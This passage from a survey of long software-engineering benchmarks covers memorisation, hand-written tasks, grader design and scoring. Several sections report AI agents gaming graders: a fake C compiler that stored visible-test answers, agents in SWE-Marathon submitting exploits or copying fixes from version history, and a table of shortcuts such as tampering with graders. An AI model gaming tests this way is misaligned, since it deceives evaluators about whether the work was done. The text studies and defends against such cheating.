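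Written requirements still have one advantage over an executable, because the benchmark builder can show how the features depend on each other. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 150 libraries in five languages, with a median of 74,000 lines of code. Each task has an overview that arranges the features in dependency layers, plus a specification for each feature. An executable doesn't show this dependency depth. Gotree, for example, has high work exposure because of its 40-odd commands, but an agent can probably add many of them in any order once it has written the code that reads and stores a tree.

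### Whether models remember the programs

All these benchmarks use public software, so models have probably seen much of the source code in training. ProgramBench tested the effect of this exposure by requiring agents to write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models did slightly better, and the rest hardly changed. If models had mostly been reproducing the original code from memory, all of them should have done worse.

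This doesn't rule out a model remembering how a program works and writing the same logic in another language. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two pieces of code can do the same thing while looking quite different, so a search for copied text can miss what a model has memorised.

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI acknowledges that memorisation could still raise the average score. Vetto adds that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily recall it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact stated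 in one direction often can't recall it in the other.

A builder could test this more directly by editing the program's source so that a few commands behave differently, then updating the documentation, recompiling the program and regenerating the tests. The new behaviour would count as correct because the executable defines what is correct. An agent that relied on memory would reproduce the old behaviour and fail, while one that studied the modified program would perform almost as well as before.

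### How close this is to ordinary development

An agent copying a program doesn't have to choose the requirements, because somebody has already decided which features to include, how they should interact and what to do in awkward cases. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. But a product manager may not know, may change their mind, or may agree to drop a feature that is too expensive, whereas running the executable gives a definite answer every time. The agent must copy even the program's bugs if a test covers them. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a version that runs a hundred times slower can still pass.

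Although the agent doesn't decide what to build, it still makes many of the decisions about how to build it, including which language to use, how to represent the data and how to divide the code. Commit0 leaves out most decisions of both kinds.

Probing a finished program is also an unusual way to work, because most developers can read the code they are working on. The four models whose actions Yang and colleagues analysed spent 23% to 34% of their steps probing. The researchers reply that engineers do something similar when they join an unfamiliar project or use a poorly documented API. That is true of some jobs, such as replacing an old system whose source is lost.

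Having a working reference program to compare against also makes it easier to succeed through local fixes. An agent can run both programs on the same input, find a line of output that differs, and patch its code to match, without ever arriving at a good overall design. This can work for a program with forty fairly separate commands, but probably less well for a language interpreter, where a poor choice about how to store values may cause errors in hundreds of places. A benchmark builder who wants to test reasoning over a whole system should therefore prefer programs whose features share a lot of code, even if those programs are shorter.

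## Writing long tasks by hand

The tasks described so far are all built from a merged pull request, a stretch of a project's history or a finished program. They take little effort to produce, but somebody has already done the work, usually in public. During 2026, several groups returned to the older, slower method of having engineers write long tasks themselves.

Someone writing a task by hand can ask for a change that nobody has made, so a model can't have memorised the solution and an agent can't look it up. They can also write tests for the request itself, whereas the tests in a harvested task were meant to confirm one patch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for avoiding harvested tasks and cites OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro. The second audit ended by calling for new evaluations built with experienced developers.

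### How SWE-Marathon accepts a task

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) is a set of 20 very large tasks by 11 authors. Experts estimate that a person would need between 40 and 400 hours for each. One task is to write a C compiler in Rust, and another is to build a working copy of Slack. The paper describes how a task gets into the set.

An engineer who knows the relevant kind of software first submits a proposal. It contains the objective, the container, any tests the agent may run, the hidden grader, an estimate of the hours needed, the rules on network access and a list of ways an agent might cheat. For the compiler task, the agent may use gcc, an existing C compiler, to assemble and link its output, but not to compile any C.

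The author must also supply a human-written reference solution. It proves the task is possible, and in some tasks it helps determine the output the grader checks for.

Automated checks then confirm that the grader passes the reference solution and fails an agent that does nothing. They catch a grader that is simply broken, but not one that accepts only the author's solution. Language models also help check the task against a rubric.

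Frontier agents then attempt each task in pilot runs, typically three. Three runs are too few to estimate difficulty well, because an agent that can solve a task 30% of the time will fail all three about a third of the time. The logs are more useful, because reviewers can read them to find out whether the agent failed at the work itself or because of an ambiguous instruction, a missing library or an unreliable test. Meanwhile, another agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. Tasks with confirmed faults are revised and checked again, and a person gives the final approval.

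Desai and colleagues then tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task and a limit of 2 to 10 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness solved the most, at 26%, according to Desai (2026) in the conference talk *SWE-Marathon*. The public leaderboard has changed since then. The pass rule is strict. A Rust version of Kubernetes, the system for managing containers, has to pass all of about 3,600 tests, so a run that fails only one scores nothing.

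Some SWE-Marathon tasks reuse existing ideas. Desai describes the project as an attempt to turn companies' published experiments with agents into repeatable tests. Anthropic had already used a team of agents to build a C compiler, and Cloudflare had used agents to rebuild the web framework Next.js. Both jobs became tasks in the benchmark. Of its 20 tasks, 14 allow internet access. For the tasks that reuse ideas, the benefit of having experts write them is that they are large and carefully checked, rather than new.

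### New changes to existing projects

DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, the startup that audited SWE-bench Pro's graders. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five languages. Epoch AI notes that the authors never submitted their solutions to those projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one task, which is to extend the ABS programming language so that a programmer can take every second or third element of a list.

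Datacurve finds its task writers through a platform where engineers compete to write challenges. Shi (2026) explains in *DeepSWE* that many are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write about. They therefore know which changes are realistic and what a mergeable solution looks like. The reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve's count, but the instructions are about half as long as Pro's. Shi concedes that some instructions still hint at a method, and that the set has too little bug-finding and refactoring.

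ExpertCrowd-SWE (November 2026) has 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal's freelance network. Each instruction is a ticket like one a senior engineer might write for a colleague. The median instruction is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

Toptal reviews a draft before the author builds anything, and sends it back if it is only "almost" good enough. Once a draft is approved, the author builds the task and runs Claude Opus 5 on it five times. If all five runs score zero, the author has to investigate, because a broken grader would also give zeros. The recorded reasons for rejecting submitted tasks include four untested reference solutions, three weak graders, three tasks or repositories that were too small, and one impossible task.

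Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but this score includes partial credit. Only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

These tasks discriminate between models much better than DeepSWE now does. In early October 2026, four models had DeepSWE scores between 71.4% and 72.3%, a gap of about one task in 113. On ExpertCrowd-SWE the same four span 34.8 points:

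| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |

Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that the wider spread comes from task design, partial credit, and rules that limit the score of a change no maintainer would merge. Partial credit can't be the main reason, because the gap between the top two models and the other two is still about 20 points when only full-credit runs count. Differences between the harnesses may also matter. DeepSWE's reference solutions are public, so newer models may have trained on them, although there is no direct evidence of this.

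Automated pipelines can produce tasks just as long, since the reference solutions in FeatureBench and SWE-Milestone are of similar size. The bigger difference is that the hand-written tasks give the agent less information. FeatureBench's long instructions list the main function signatures, while an agent given a 148-word ticket has to work out where the change belongs and what else it affects. This better tests whether the agent can reason about a system, but each task still has a work exposure of 1.

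### Requests that build on each other

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses continuous evaluation on a much larger scale. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, between 5 and 15 per task, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes a Lua 5.1 interpreter in Java, then upgrades its own code to support 5.2, and so on up to 5.5. The first step of such a task can be very large. For example, the reference solution for a PHP 5.6 interpreter has about 37,000 lines.

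Zeng and colleagues take the requirements from published specifications, release notes or the behaviour of an existing program. Where possible, they build the grader from the same material, such as Lua's official test suite, which makes it less likely that tests will check for something missing from the instructions. However, the tasks are less novel, since models were presumably trained on the code of several Lua interpreters. On one task, the team checked for copying by comparing the agents' code with the original library, simdutf. In the median step, 9% of the added lines appeared somewhere in the original, and some of those would match by chance. The team acknowledges that this check can't detect code that a model has remembered and rewritten.

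A run solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of tasks, and 38 of the 69 tasks were solved by no model. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing, an agent would solve an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher, so passed steps must cluster in certain tasks and runs.

The task families also had very different results. The figures below pool all nine models.

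| Family | Tasks | What each step requires | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Speed up another group of functions in a library | 15.0% |
| Migration | 13 | Move an old program to the next version of its framework or language | 13.9% |
| New features | 18 | Add what the project's next release added | 5.1% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | Support the next version of a standard or tool | 2.9% |

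The poor results on version upgrades may have more to do with the huge first step than with the number of steps that depend on one another. Each version builds on the last, whereas some optimisation tasks treat a separate group of functions at each step and may have a dependency depth close to 1. But migrations are just as sequential as upgrades, with up to 13 steps, and agents solved nearly five times as many of them. Migration agents had internet access and started from a working program, while agents in the upgrade tasks first had to build one.

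FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, gives agents even longer for a single request. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents ran for an average of 11 hours per task on the first version and failed almost every task. The second version came out in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, it gives agents up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks, which include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig and training a weather-forecasting model. The second version gives partial credit, and its headline score is the mean of five runs per task.

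The table compares the design and results of the four larger benchmarks. They are scored by different rules, and one benchmark's results come from an older model, so the scores can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Size of a task | How a run earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40–400 hours (expert estimate) | Every required check must pass | 26% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
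| DeepSWE | 113 | 668 lines (mean) | Pass or fail | 72.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 471 lines (median) | Partial credit | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Multi-step SWE | 69 | 5–15 steps of 2–4 hours | Every step must pass | 18.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

### What a hand-written task costs

FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, provides the clearest figure for what it costs to write tasks by hand. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At an assumed $100 an hour, writing the tasks would cost more than $4,000 each and $600,000 in total, excluding reviewers' pay.

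Much of this time goes into testing the grader. The author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and then writes four more solutions that should earn different scores. An experienced lead reviews the task over several rounds, and then a researcher from Cognition, the company that made FrontierCode, reviews it too. FrontierCode's solutions are smaller than DeepSWE's, so unless the author can adapt existing code, 40 hours may well be too little for a task of several hundred lines, and is certainly too little for one that takes an expert 400 hours.

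Badertdinov and colleagues spent about 6 cents in model fees on installation for each harvested task in SWE-rebench V2, but those tasks haven't had a careful human review. Few long tasks survived review for SWE-bench Verified. At that survival rate, with three two-hour reviews per candidate, finding one sound long task would take about 50 hours of checking. Writing a long task would then cost roughly as much as finding one among harvested candidates, and the written task would be new. The two-hour figure is a guess, and better automatic filters would favour harvesting. Still, the estimate helps explain why builders who wanted long, reliable tasks went back to having experts write them.

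Some of the hours spent writing tasks also produce nothing usable. Thirty-nine experts worked on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final set contains tasks by only 17 of them.

The cost of writing tasks by hand keeps these sets small. SWE-Marathon's 26% comes from 100 runs on only 20 tasks. The 95% margin of error would be about 9 points if the runs were independent, but about 19 points if an agent always passed or always failed a given task. Running more tasks is also expensive, since a full set of SWE-Marathon runs costs tens of thousands of dollars.

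With 100 tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues get margins of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and less than 2 points from rerunning the agents on the same tasks. The margins for task choice may still be too narrow, because 17 people wrote the tasks, about six each, and tasks by the same person probably share features that suit some models better than others.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) argues for generating tasks from past bug fixes because of the cost of writing them by hand. That argument is hard to rebut for training, where a model needs many thousands of tasks. A benchmark can work with about a hundred good ones, although a three-point difference in scores then doesn't mean much.

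### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark builders don't want to pay for tasks that every model can solve, so Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 partly because they were difficult for current frontier models. This leaves room for scores to improve, but Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% doesn't estimate how well it would do on the tickets engineers ordinarily write, because tasks it would have handled easily were more likely to be excluded.

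If review misses any impossible tasks, selecting for difficulty also raises their share of the benchmark, because they look like very hard ones. Suppose 15 of 300 candidates are impossible. If the builder keeps the hardest 100, all 15 will probably be among them, and their share will rise from 5% to 15%.

The hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE is to add an export format to CirC, a compiler. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may be too difficult for them, but when such different models fail in nearly the same way, the cause could also be an unstated requirement. The reference solution passes, as it must for every task. Testing a different correct solution would be a stronger check, but only 35 of the 100 tasks include one. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders.

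A builder could limit the damage by finishing all quality checks before looking at any scores, and by publishing results for the tasks rejected as too easy alongside results for the final set. Publishing both would also show how much of the final set's difficulty comes from removing easy tasks.

### Automation in the hand-written sets

"Hand-written" mostly means that a person decides what the task asks for. In all these processes, software runs the basic checks and agents do the pilot runs. Toptal lets authors use AI to set up a task's environment, but not to come up with the idea or write the reference solution. It also compared every task with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and had a language model examine the closest matches. Cognition uses its own coding agent, Devin, to look for ways to cheat FrontierCode's graders.

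Multi-step SWE is a borderline case. Experts with at least five years of experience reviewed every task twice, but Zeng and colleagues don't say that the experts wrote them. The reference solutions are up to 42,000 lines long, so agents may well have written much of the code.

Several of these builders also sell related products or services. Datacurve sells training data, and Shi presents DeepSWE as part of the company's effort to show that its data improves models. Abundant AI, where Desai works, builds training environments for AI developers. Toptal hires out engineers, and Cognition sells a coding agent. A company that sells tasks to AI developers benefits when a benchmark shows those developers' models failing at that kind of task, which is another reason to want outside checks.

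The benchmarks differ in how much outsiders can check. Desai and colleagues released SWE-Marathon's tasks and the complete logs of its runs, and Zeng and colleagues released all their tasks. Toptal published 24 of its 100 tasks, and Cognition has no plans to publish any of FrontierCode's. Withholding tasks keeps their solutions out of training data but also prevents the kind of independent audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

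## Writing graders that accept right answers and reject shortcuts

The grader for a long task can fail correct work (a false rejection) or pass incorrect work (a false acceptance). Both mistakes become more likely as tasks get longer.

### Why long tasks are harder to grade

A large feature has many more sensible solutions than a one-line bug fix, because the agent chooses the names, the file layout and what to do in cases the instruction doesn't cover. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a talk on the company's benchmark of 100 tasks, gives an example from Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations. Harbor recognises a task with several steps by a directory named `steps`, but its developers could just as easily have chosen `phases`. A test that requires `steps` would be too narrow unless the instruction gives that name.

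Small error rates also add up over a sequence. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct work at each of eight steps, and the errors were independent, about 15% of flawless runs would miss full credit.

Long runs also give agents more time to look for shortcuts. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found that attempts to cheat used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

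No single method suits every task, and many graders combine several of these:

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run a specification's official tests | Languages, protocols, file formats | Models may know the public tests |
| Compare with a reference implementation | Clones and rewrites | The agent may have to copy accidental behaviour |
| Replay recorded behaviour | Migrations | The untouched program passes |
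| Measure speed after checking the output | Optimisation | Stored answers can look like speed |
| Have an agent write tests for each submission | Open-ended features | Higher cost, and verdicts can vary |
| Have an agent operate the interface | Web applications | The agent may misjudge what it sees |

### Deciding what a test may require

Builders can avoid many false rejections by taking the instruction and the tests from the same source, as Zeng and colleagues did in Multi-step SWE. For a database engine, the agent gets the documentation of each release, and the grader often compares the engine's answers with those of SQLite, an established database. For CityVoice, a web application that the agent moves to newer versions of the Rails framework, the grader replays recordings of the original application and requires the same behaviour except where the instruction documents a change.

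As in ProgramBench, their graders also test the program almost entirely through its command line, API, network protocol or file format, so the agent can organise the code as it likes. The few checks that read the source enforce rules stated in the instruction, such as which language to use.

A short instruction can't mention everything that matters, so a builder also needs a rule for unstated requirements. Snorkel AI's talk allows three kinds of test:

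- **Requested behaviour.** The instruction asks for it.
- **Established practice in the codebase.** A new API endpoint should use the project's existing authentication system, for example.
- **General practice with no defensible alternative.** An endpoint that could return 20 million items has to limit or split its output.

The second and third kinds leave room for disagreement. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) measured how often automated auditors agreed about faults in 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When cheaper models judged whether a task's instruction and grader were mismatched, their agreement had a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A builder should therefore get more than one opinion before including a test for something the instruction doesn't mention.

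### Visible tests and hidden tests

Engineers normally run tests as they work, so many benchmarks, like MirrorCode, let agents see some tests and hold back others for grading. The visible tests help the agent confirm that it has understood the task.

The visible tests can still mislead an agent if they cover the wrong things. In one Multi-step SWE task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every visible test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only 2 visible tests covered the layout of floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

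*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible scores can overstate success. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covers one feature, and each hidden test combines several. In a database task, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The reference solution passes both sets. The overstatement is calculated as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

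Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Code size alone is a poor predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench isn't deliberate cheating, though the paper treats all of it as reward hacking. The clearest cheat was a C "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.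 Almost every run passes the visible tests, so the gap mostly measures failure on the hidden ones and is better evidence of poor integration than of dishonesty.

More visible tests don't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

Running an agent many times and keeping the attempt with the highest visible test score can select a fake over real work. In the compiler case, the agent had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

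### Tests written for each submission

A test written in advance has to know what to call. This is why SWE-bench Pro's instructions contain so many names. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* home page contrasts Pro's 6,008-character Open Library instruction, which contains about 39 code symbols, with a 639-character chat message that contains none. To grade work from such short messages, Snorkel AI has an agent write tests after the solution exists:

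1. An expert writes a recipe in advance. It describes the behaviour to check and how to exercise it, but not the names the solution must use.
2. A validation agent reads the recipe and the submitted patch, then writes test scripts that fit that patch.
3. A language model reviews the scripts and can ask for changes. It can also discard the run if the scripts are invalid or the validation agent seems to be helping the solution pass.
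4. The final scripts run on several inputs, with no language model involved.

For the Harbor task, the recipe covers running several steps in order and combining their results. Existing single-step tasks already have a fixed interface, so an ordinary prewritten test checks that they still work.

Snorkel AI first assumed that a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but the agents made many kinds of mistakes. The team now runs the tests repeatedly on the reference solution, which has to pass every time, and on an empty solution, which has to fail. A test may still assume a particular API route or data format that the instruction never required. Agents solved all but about five tasks when given more guidance, so few tasks are impossible, but this doesn't show how often the tests reject an unusual but valid design.

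The benchmark's main score counts only "tasteful" solutions, which must work and also pass quality checks, including a limit on bloat and a comparison with the project's usual practices. Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% in July 2026. For about half the tasks, no agent produced a tasteful solution, although on most of those at least one agent passed the basic behavioural checks. A low score therefore does not measure how often the code fails to work.

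Agents can also test a program by using it. Three SWE-Marathon tasks, which ask for working copies of Slack, Mastodon and Excel, require this check in addition to ordinary tests. One Slack copy passed its backend tests, but an agent using it in a browser found that users couldn't get past the registration window. The run's reward is the lower of the two results, so good backend code can't make up for an unusable interface.

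A browser agent's reliability as a grader depends on what it has to check. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, compared a browser agent's verdicts with human ones on 300 test executions. The two agreed exactly on 95.0% of the 261 that people could assess from screenshots, but on only 38.5% of the 39 that needed live inspection. Ordinary tests are probably safer for behaviour that a screenshot can't show.

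### When every test passes but nobody did the work

A migration changes a program's language, framework or build system but keeps its behaviour, so there may be no fail-to-pass tests. If the grader only replays recorded behaviour, an agent can submit the unchanged repository and get a perfect score. Adding more recordings doesn't help, because the original program passes those too.

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, grade 20 migrations in three stages:

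1. **Migration audit.** A language model reads the old and new source code and answers specific questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. A single failed question gives the run a score of zero.
2. **Behavioural tests.** The new program must pass every check recorded from the original. There are about 6,500 per task on average.
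3. **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents get an hour each to find a remaining difference. Each must produce a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the submission.

A run that passes the first two stages gets 0.4 points, plus 0.1 for each of the six agents that finds nothing.

Of 520 runs, 118 passed every behavioural test. The audit rejected 30 of these, and the verification agents found differences in 60 of the other 88. Only 28 runs passed all three stages, so the behavioural tests alone would have accepted more than four times as many.

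Five of the 30 had translated cmark, a text-formatting program, from C to Rust, but line by line and with C's manual memory management. The audit rejected them because they lacked the safety that is the main reason for moving to Rust. Someone else might call these poor migrations rather than missing ones. Two outside researchers agreed with the audit on 89.7% of 156 runs, and the audit was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. But the researchers used the same criteria as the audit, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are right.

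The results of the third stage depend heavily on which models do the checking. The two agents running Claude Opus 5 found differences in 53% and 56% of the submissions they examined, while the other four found them in 22% to 26%. Without Opus 5, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. A builder comparing models with this method should use the same checking agents for all of them; otherwise, scores will fall as the checkers improve.

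Some of the differences were tiny. One program handled an upload differently if a request header contained an extra space. Rejecting a migration for this is fair if the task requires identical behaviour. In most feature tasks, though, the reference solution does things that nobody asked for, and a correct solution can differ from it in those respects.

### Control submissions

Before testing any model, builders can catch many grader faults by running the grader on submissions whose correct result they already know. ExpertCrowd-SWE, the set of 100 tasks by Toptal's engineers, uses six kinds of these submissions. The table shows how many tasks Vrdoljak and colleagues report for each kind.

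| Submission | Required result | Fault it can reveal | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full credit | Broken tests or environment | 100 |
| Untouched repository | Zero | Tests that pass without any work | 100 |
| Change to comments only | Zero | Credit for merely editing a file | 100 |
| Different correct solution | Pass | Tests tied to one design | 35 |
| Lazy or empty solution | Low score | Tests that check too little | 42 |
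| Deliberate cheat | Fail | Weaknesses an agent could exploit | 30 |

The first three take few enough resources to run automatically for every task. Writing a different correct solution takes much more work because someone has to solve the task again, but it tests most directly for false rejections. The person who writes it should not have seen the reference solution, or they may make the same unstated assumptions.

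When tasks come in a sequence, the graders also need to be checked against the code from the previous step. Zeng and colleagues make sure this code fails the tests for each step's new requirements, so an agent can't pass by leaving its work unchanged.

Rerunning the reference solution after release is also worthwhile, because a task can break when something it depends on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that this check catches every such case, while cheaper model auditors often gave conflicting answers about which tasks had the problem.

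### How many verdicts are wrong

Hand-written graders probably reject correct work far less often than tests inherited from pull requests do. Datacurve's audit, which used a language-model judge, found many errors in SWE-bench Pro's inherited tests but almost none in the hand-written graders of DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark.

False acceptances are harder to rule out. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in runs that had already passed. For each run, an agent listed the instruction's requirements, looked for one the patch might violate, and wrote a test for it. The test counted against the run only if the reference solution passed it, the submitted patch failed it, and a second agent confirmed that the instruction required the behaviour being tested.

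Their examples include DeepSWE's task of adding stepped slices to the ABS language. One passing solution mishandled programs that assigned a list to a reversed slice of itself, because it overwrote elements it still had to read. The official tests missed this because they only assigned separate lists. A judge could easily overlook such a case without running a test for it.

Across five benchmarks, including DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, Yao and colleagues found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs, or 34.4%. Rejecting those runs would lower the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The 34.4% figure combines results from hand-written graders with results from the graders of SWE-bench Verified and Pro, so it isn't an error rate for either kind.

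The corrected success rate may also be too low. The method examines only passing runs, so it cannot identify correct work that a grader rejected. Agents, rather than people, also decide what the instruction requires. The reference solution passes every new test by design, so the results don't show how many ordinary engineers' patches would pass tests produced by the same search.

Fixing a grader's false passes and false failures can leave the average score almost unchanged. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of shorter code-generation tasks, repaired its tests and regraded 1,890 programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The number of passes rose by only four, so the average alone would have hidden nearly all the errors.

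Builders can make this kind of search cheaper by reusing tests, because agents often make the same mistake on the same task. Yao and colleagues audited a random sample of runs in depth and applied the resulting tests to all the other runs. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the violations for 15.4% of the cost.

### Shortcuts and defences

Zeng and colleagues group the shortcuts their graders have to block into four types:

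| Shortcut | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the grader | Rebuild the program from source in a separate container, and keep the agent's code away from the scores and expected answers |
| Memorising answers | Grade on hidden cases, with new or altered inputs |
| Handing the work to an existing program | Restrict network access, remove existing implementations, and check whether the submission calls one |
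| Satisfying a check without the required feature | Use tests that trivial answers fail, and inspect the running program rather than its settings |

Like them, Desai and colleagues attacked their own graders before release. The SWE-Marathon team found and fixed 12 working exploits this way. Each new defence also has to be tested against the reference solution, because a check that blocks cheating can block honest work too.

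Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up a solution, but it wouldn't have stopped the shortcuts that Desai and colleagues observed, which all happened inside the container. Partial credit also needs safeguards, because a submission can earn points from easy checks while missing the main requirement. ExpertCrowd-SWE caps the score of a run that fails an essential check and gives zero to a run that breaks certain basic rules, such as a ban on editing the project's own tests.

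### How often agents try to cheat

Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs using a language model that read each run's log, submitted files and test results, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had tried something resembling an exploit, and at least 0.85 meant it had submitted one. By this measure, agents made an attempt in 13.8% of runs and submitted an exploit in 132 (10.2%), none of which earned a reward.

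GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26.0% of its 200 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. But in Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 copied fixes from the version history and GPT-5.5 never did. A model's rate on one benchmark evidently depends on which shortcuts are available there, so it is weak evidence of how honest the model is in general.

All the SWE-Marathon rates are lower bounds, because the audit can find only behaviour that leaves evidence in the files or logs, or that triggers one of the grader's checks. An agent that fits its code to the visible tests may leave no such evidence. The finding that no shortcut earned a reward has the same limitation, because a successful exploit that the judge missed would look like a legitimate pass.

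A log review is easier to check if the judge answers narrow questions. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark based on a compiler for numerical code, reviewed 1,393 runs this way. Its judges look for weakened existing tests, patches with no real code, new tests that don't use the requested feature, and new tests that would pass whatever the code did. A person can confirm each fault from a few lines of the patch. The judges don't have to decide whether the patch is correct, which would mean solving the task again. A builder still needs engineers to read a random sample of the passing submissions for shortcuts that no one has thought to list.

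## Choosing the score, the budget and the number of runs

A grader for a long task produces dozens or thousands of results, one for each test or check. The builder has to decide how to combine them into a score, how much time and money a run may use, and how many runs to pay for. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

### Combining the results

The strictest scoring rule gives credit only if every check passes. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) applies it to 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The benchmark comes from Replit, a platform whose users build software by sending an agent one feature request after another. Agents build the products over 241 such requests, about 14 per product. A browser agent then works through each finished product's test plans (544 in all, an average of 32 per product), and the build passes only if every plan passes.

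The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Such a gap is mostly to be expected, because a fully working product has to pass every plan. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of products with 32 plans would pass them all. The actual figure is somewhat higher, probably because failures tend to cluster in the same builds.

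The same arithmetic turns a small improvement on each plan into a large jump in the strict score. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on ViBench's public products rose from 3% to 53%. An improvement from 90% to 98% on each plan would produce almost exactly that rise. Far more users would get a working product, but the models may have improved less abruptly than the strict score did. No open-weight model delivered a single working product, so the strict score doesn't show which of them came closest.

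Small grader errors add up over 32 plans, as they do over a sequence of steps, so Catasta validated the grading protocol specifically for the strict score.

The share of tests passed is a smoother measure than a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task, but it gives the most weight to whatever the test writer happened to test most. Vetto removed duplicate tests from its ProgramBench tasks for this reason. *NL2Repo-Pro* criticizes both measures, because a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how much of the work is usable and a test pass rate can overstate it.

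Counting steps is a compromise in which a run earns credit for each step it passes but none for a partly completed step. This works best when the steps are similar in size, but in Multi-step SWE, writing a whole interpreter counts as one step, as does a later upgrade to it. Zeng and colleagues publish the step results but rank models by whole tasks.

Their especially harsh rule for optimisation steps requires correct output and an average speedup greater than the reference solution's. If the reference makes the code 10 times faster, an agent that makes it 9.9 times faster scores zero, just like an agent that changes nothing.

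A continuous score avoids this cliff. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, present 26 engineering tasks from the company Mercor, eight of them in software. They score each result *r* as

(*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

where *b* is the result of the starting solution and *c* is an estimated ceiling. Anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The difficulty is in choosing *c*. For six tasks it is an exact answer, such as solving every chess puzzle. For another six it is an engineering estimate of what the hardware or physics allows, and for two it is simply a target the task's authors set. Half the available progress on one task may therefore be much harder to achieve than half on another, and the average is not a percentage of what a human expert could do.

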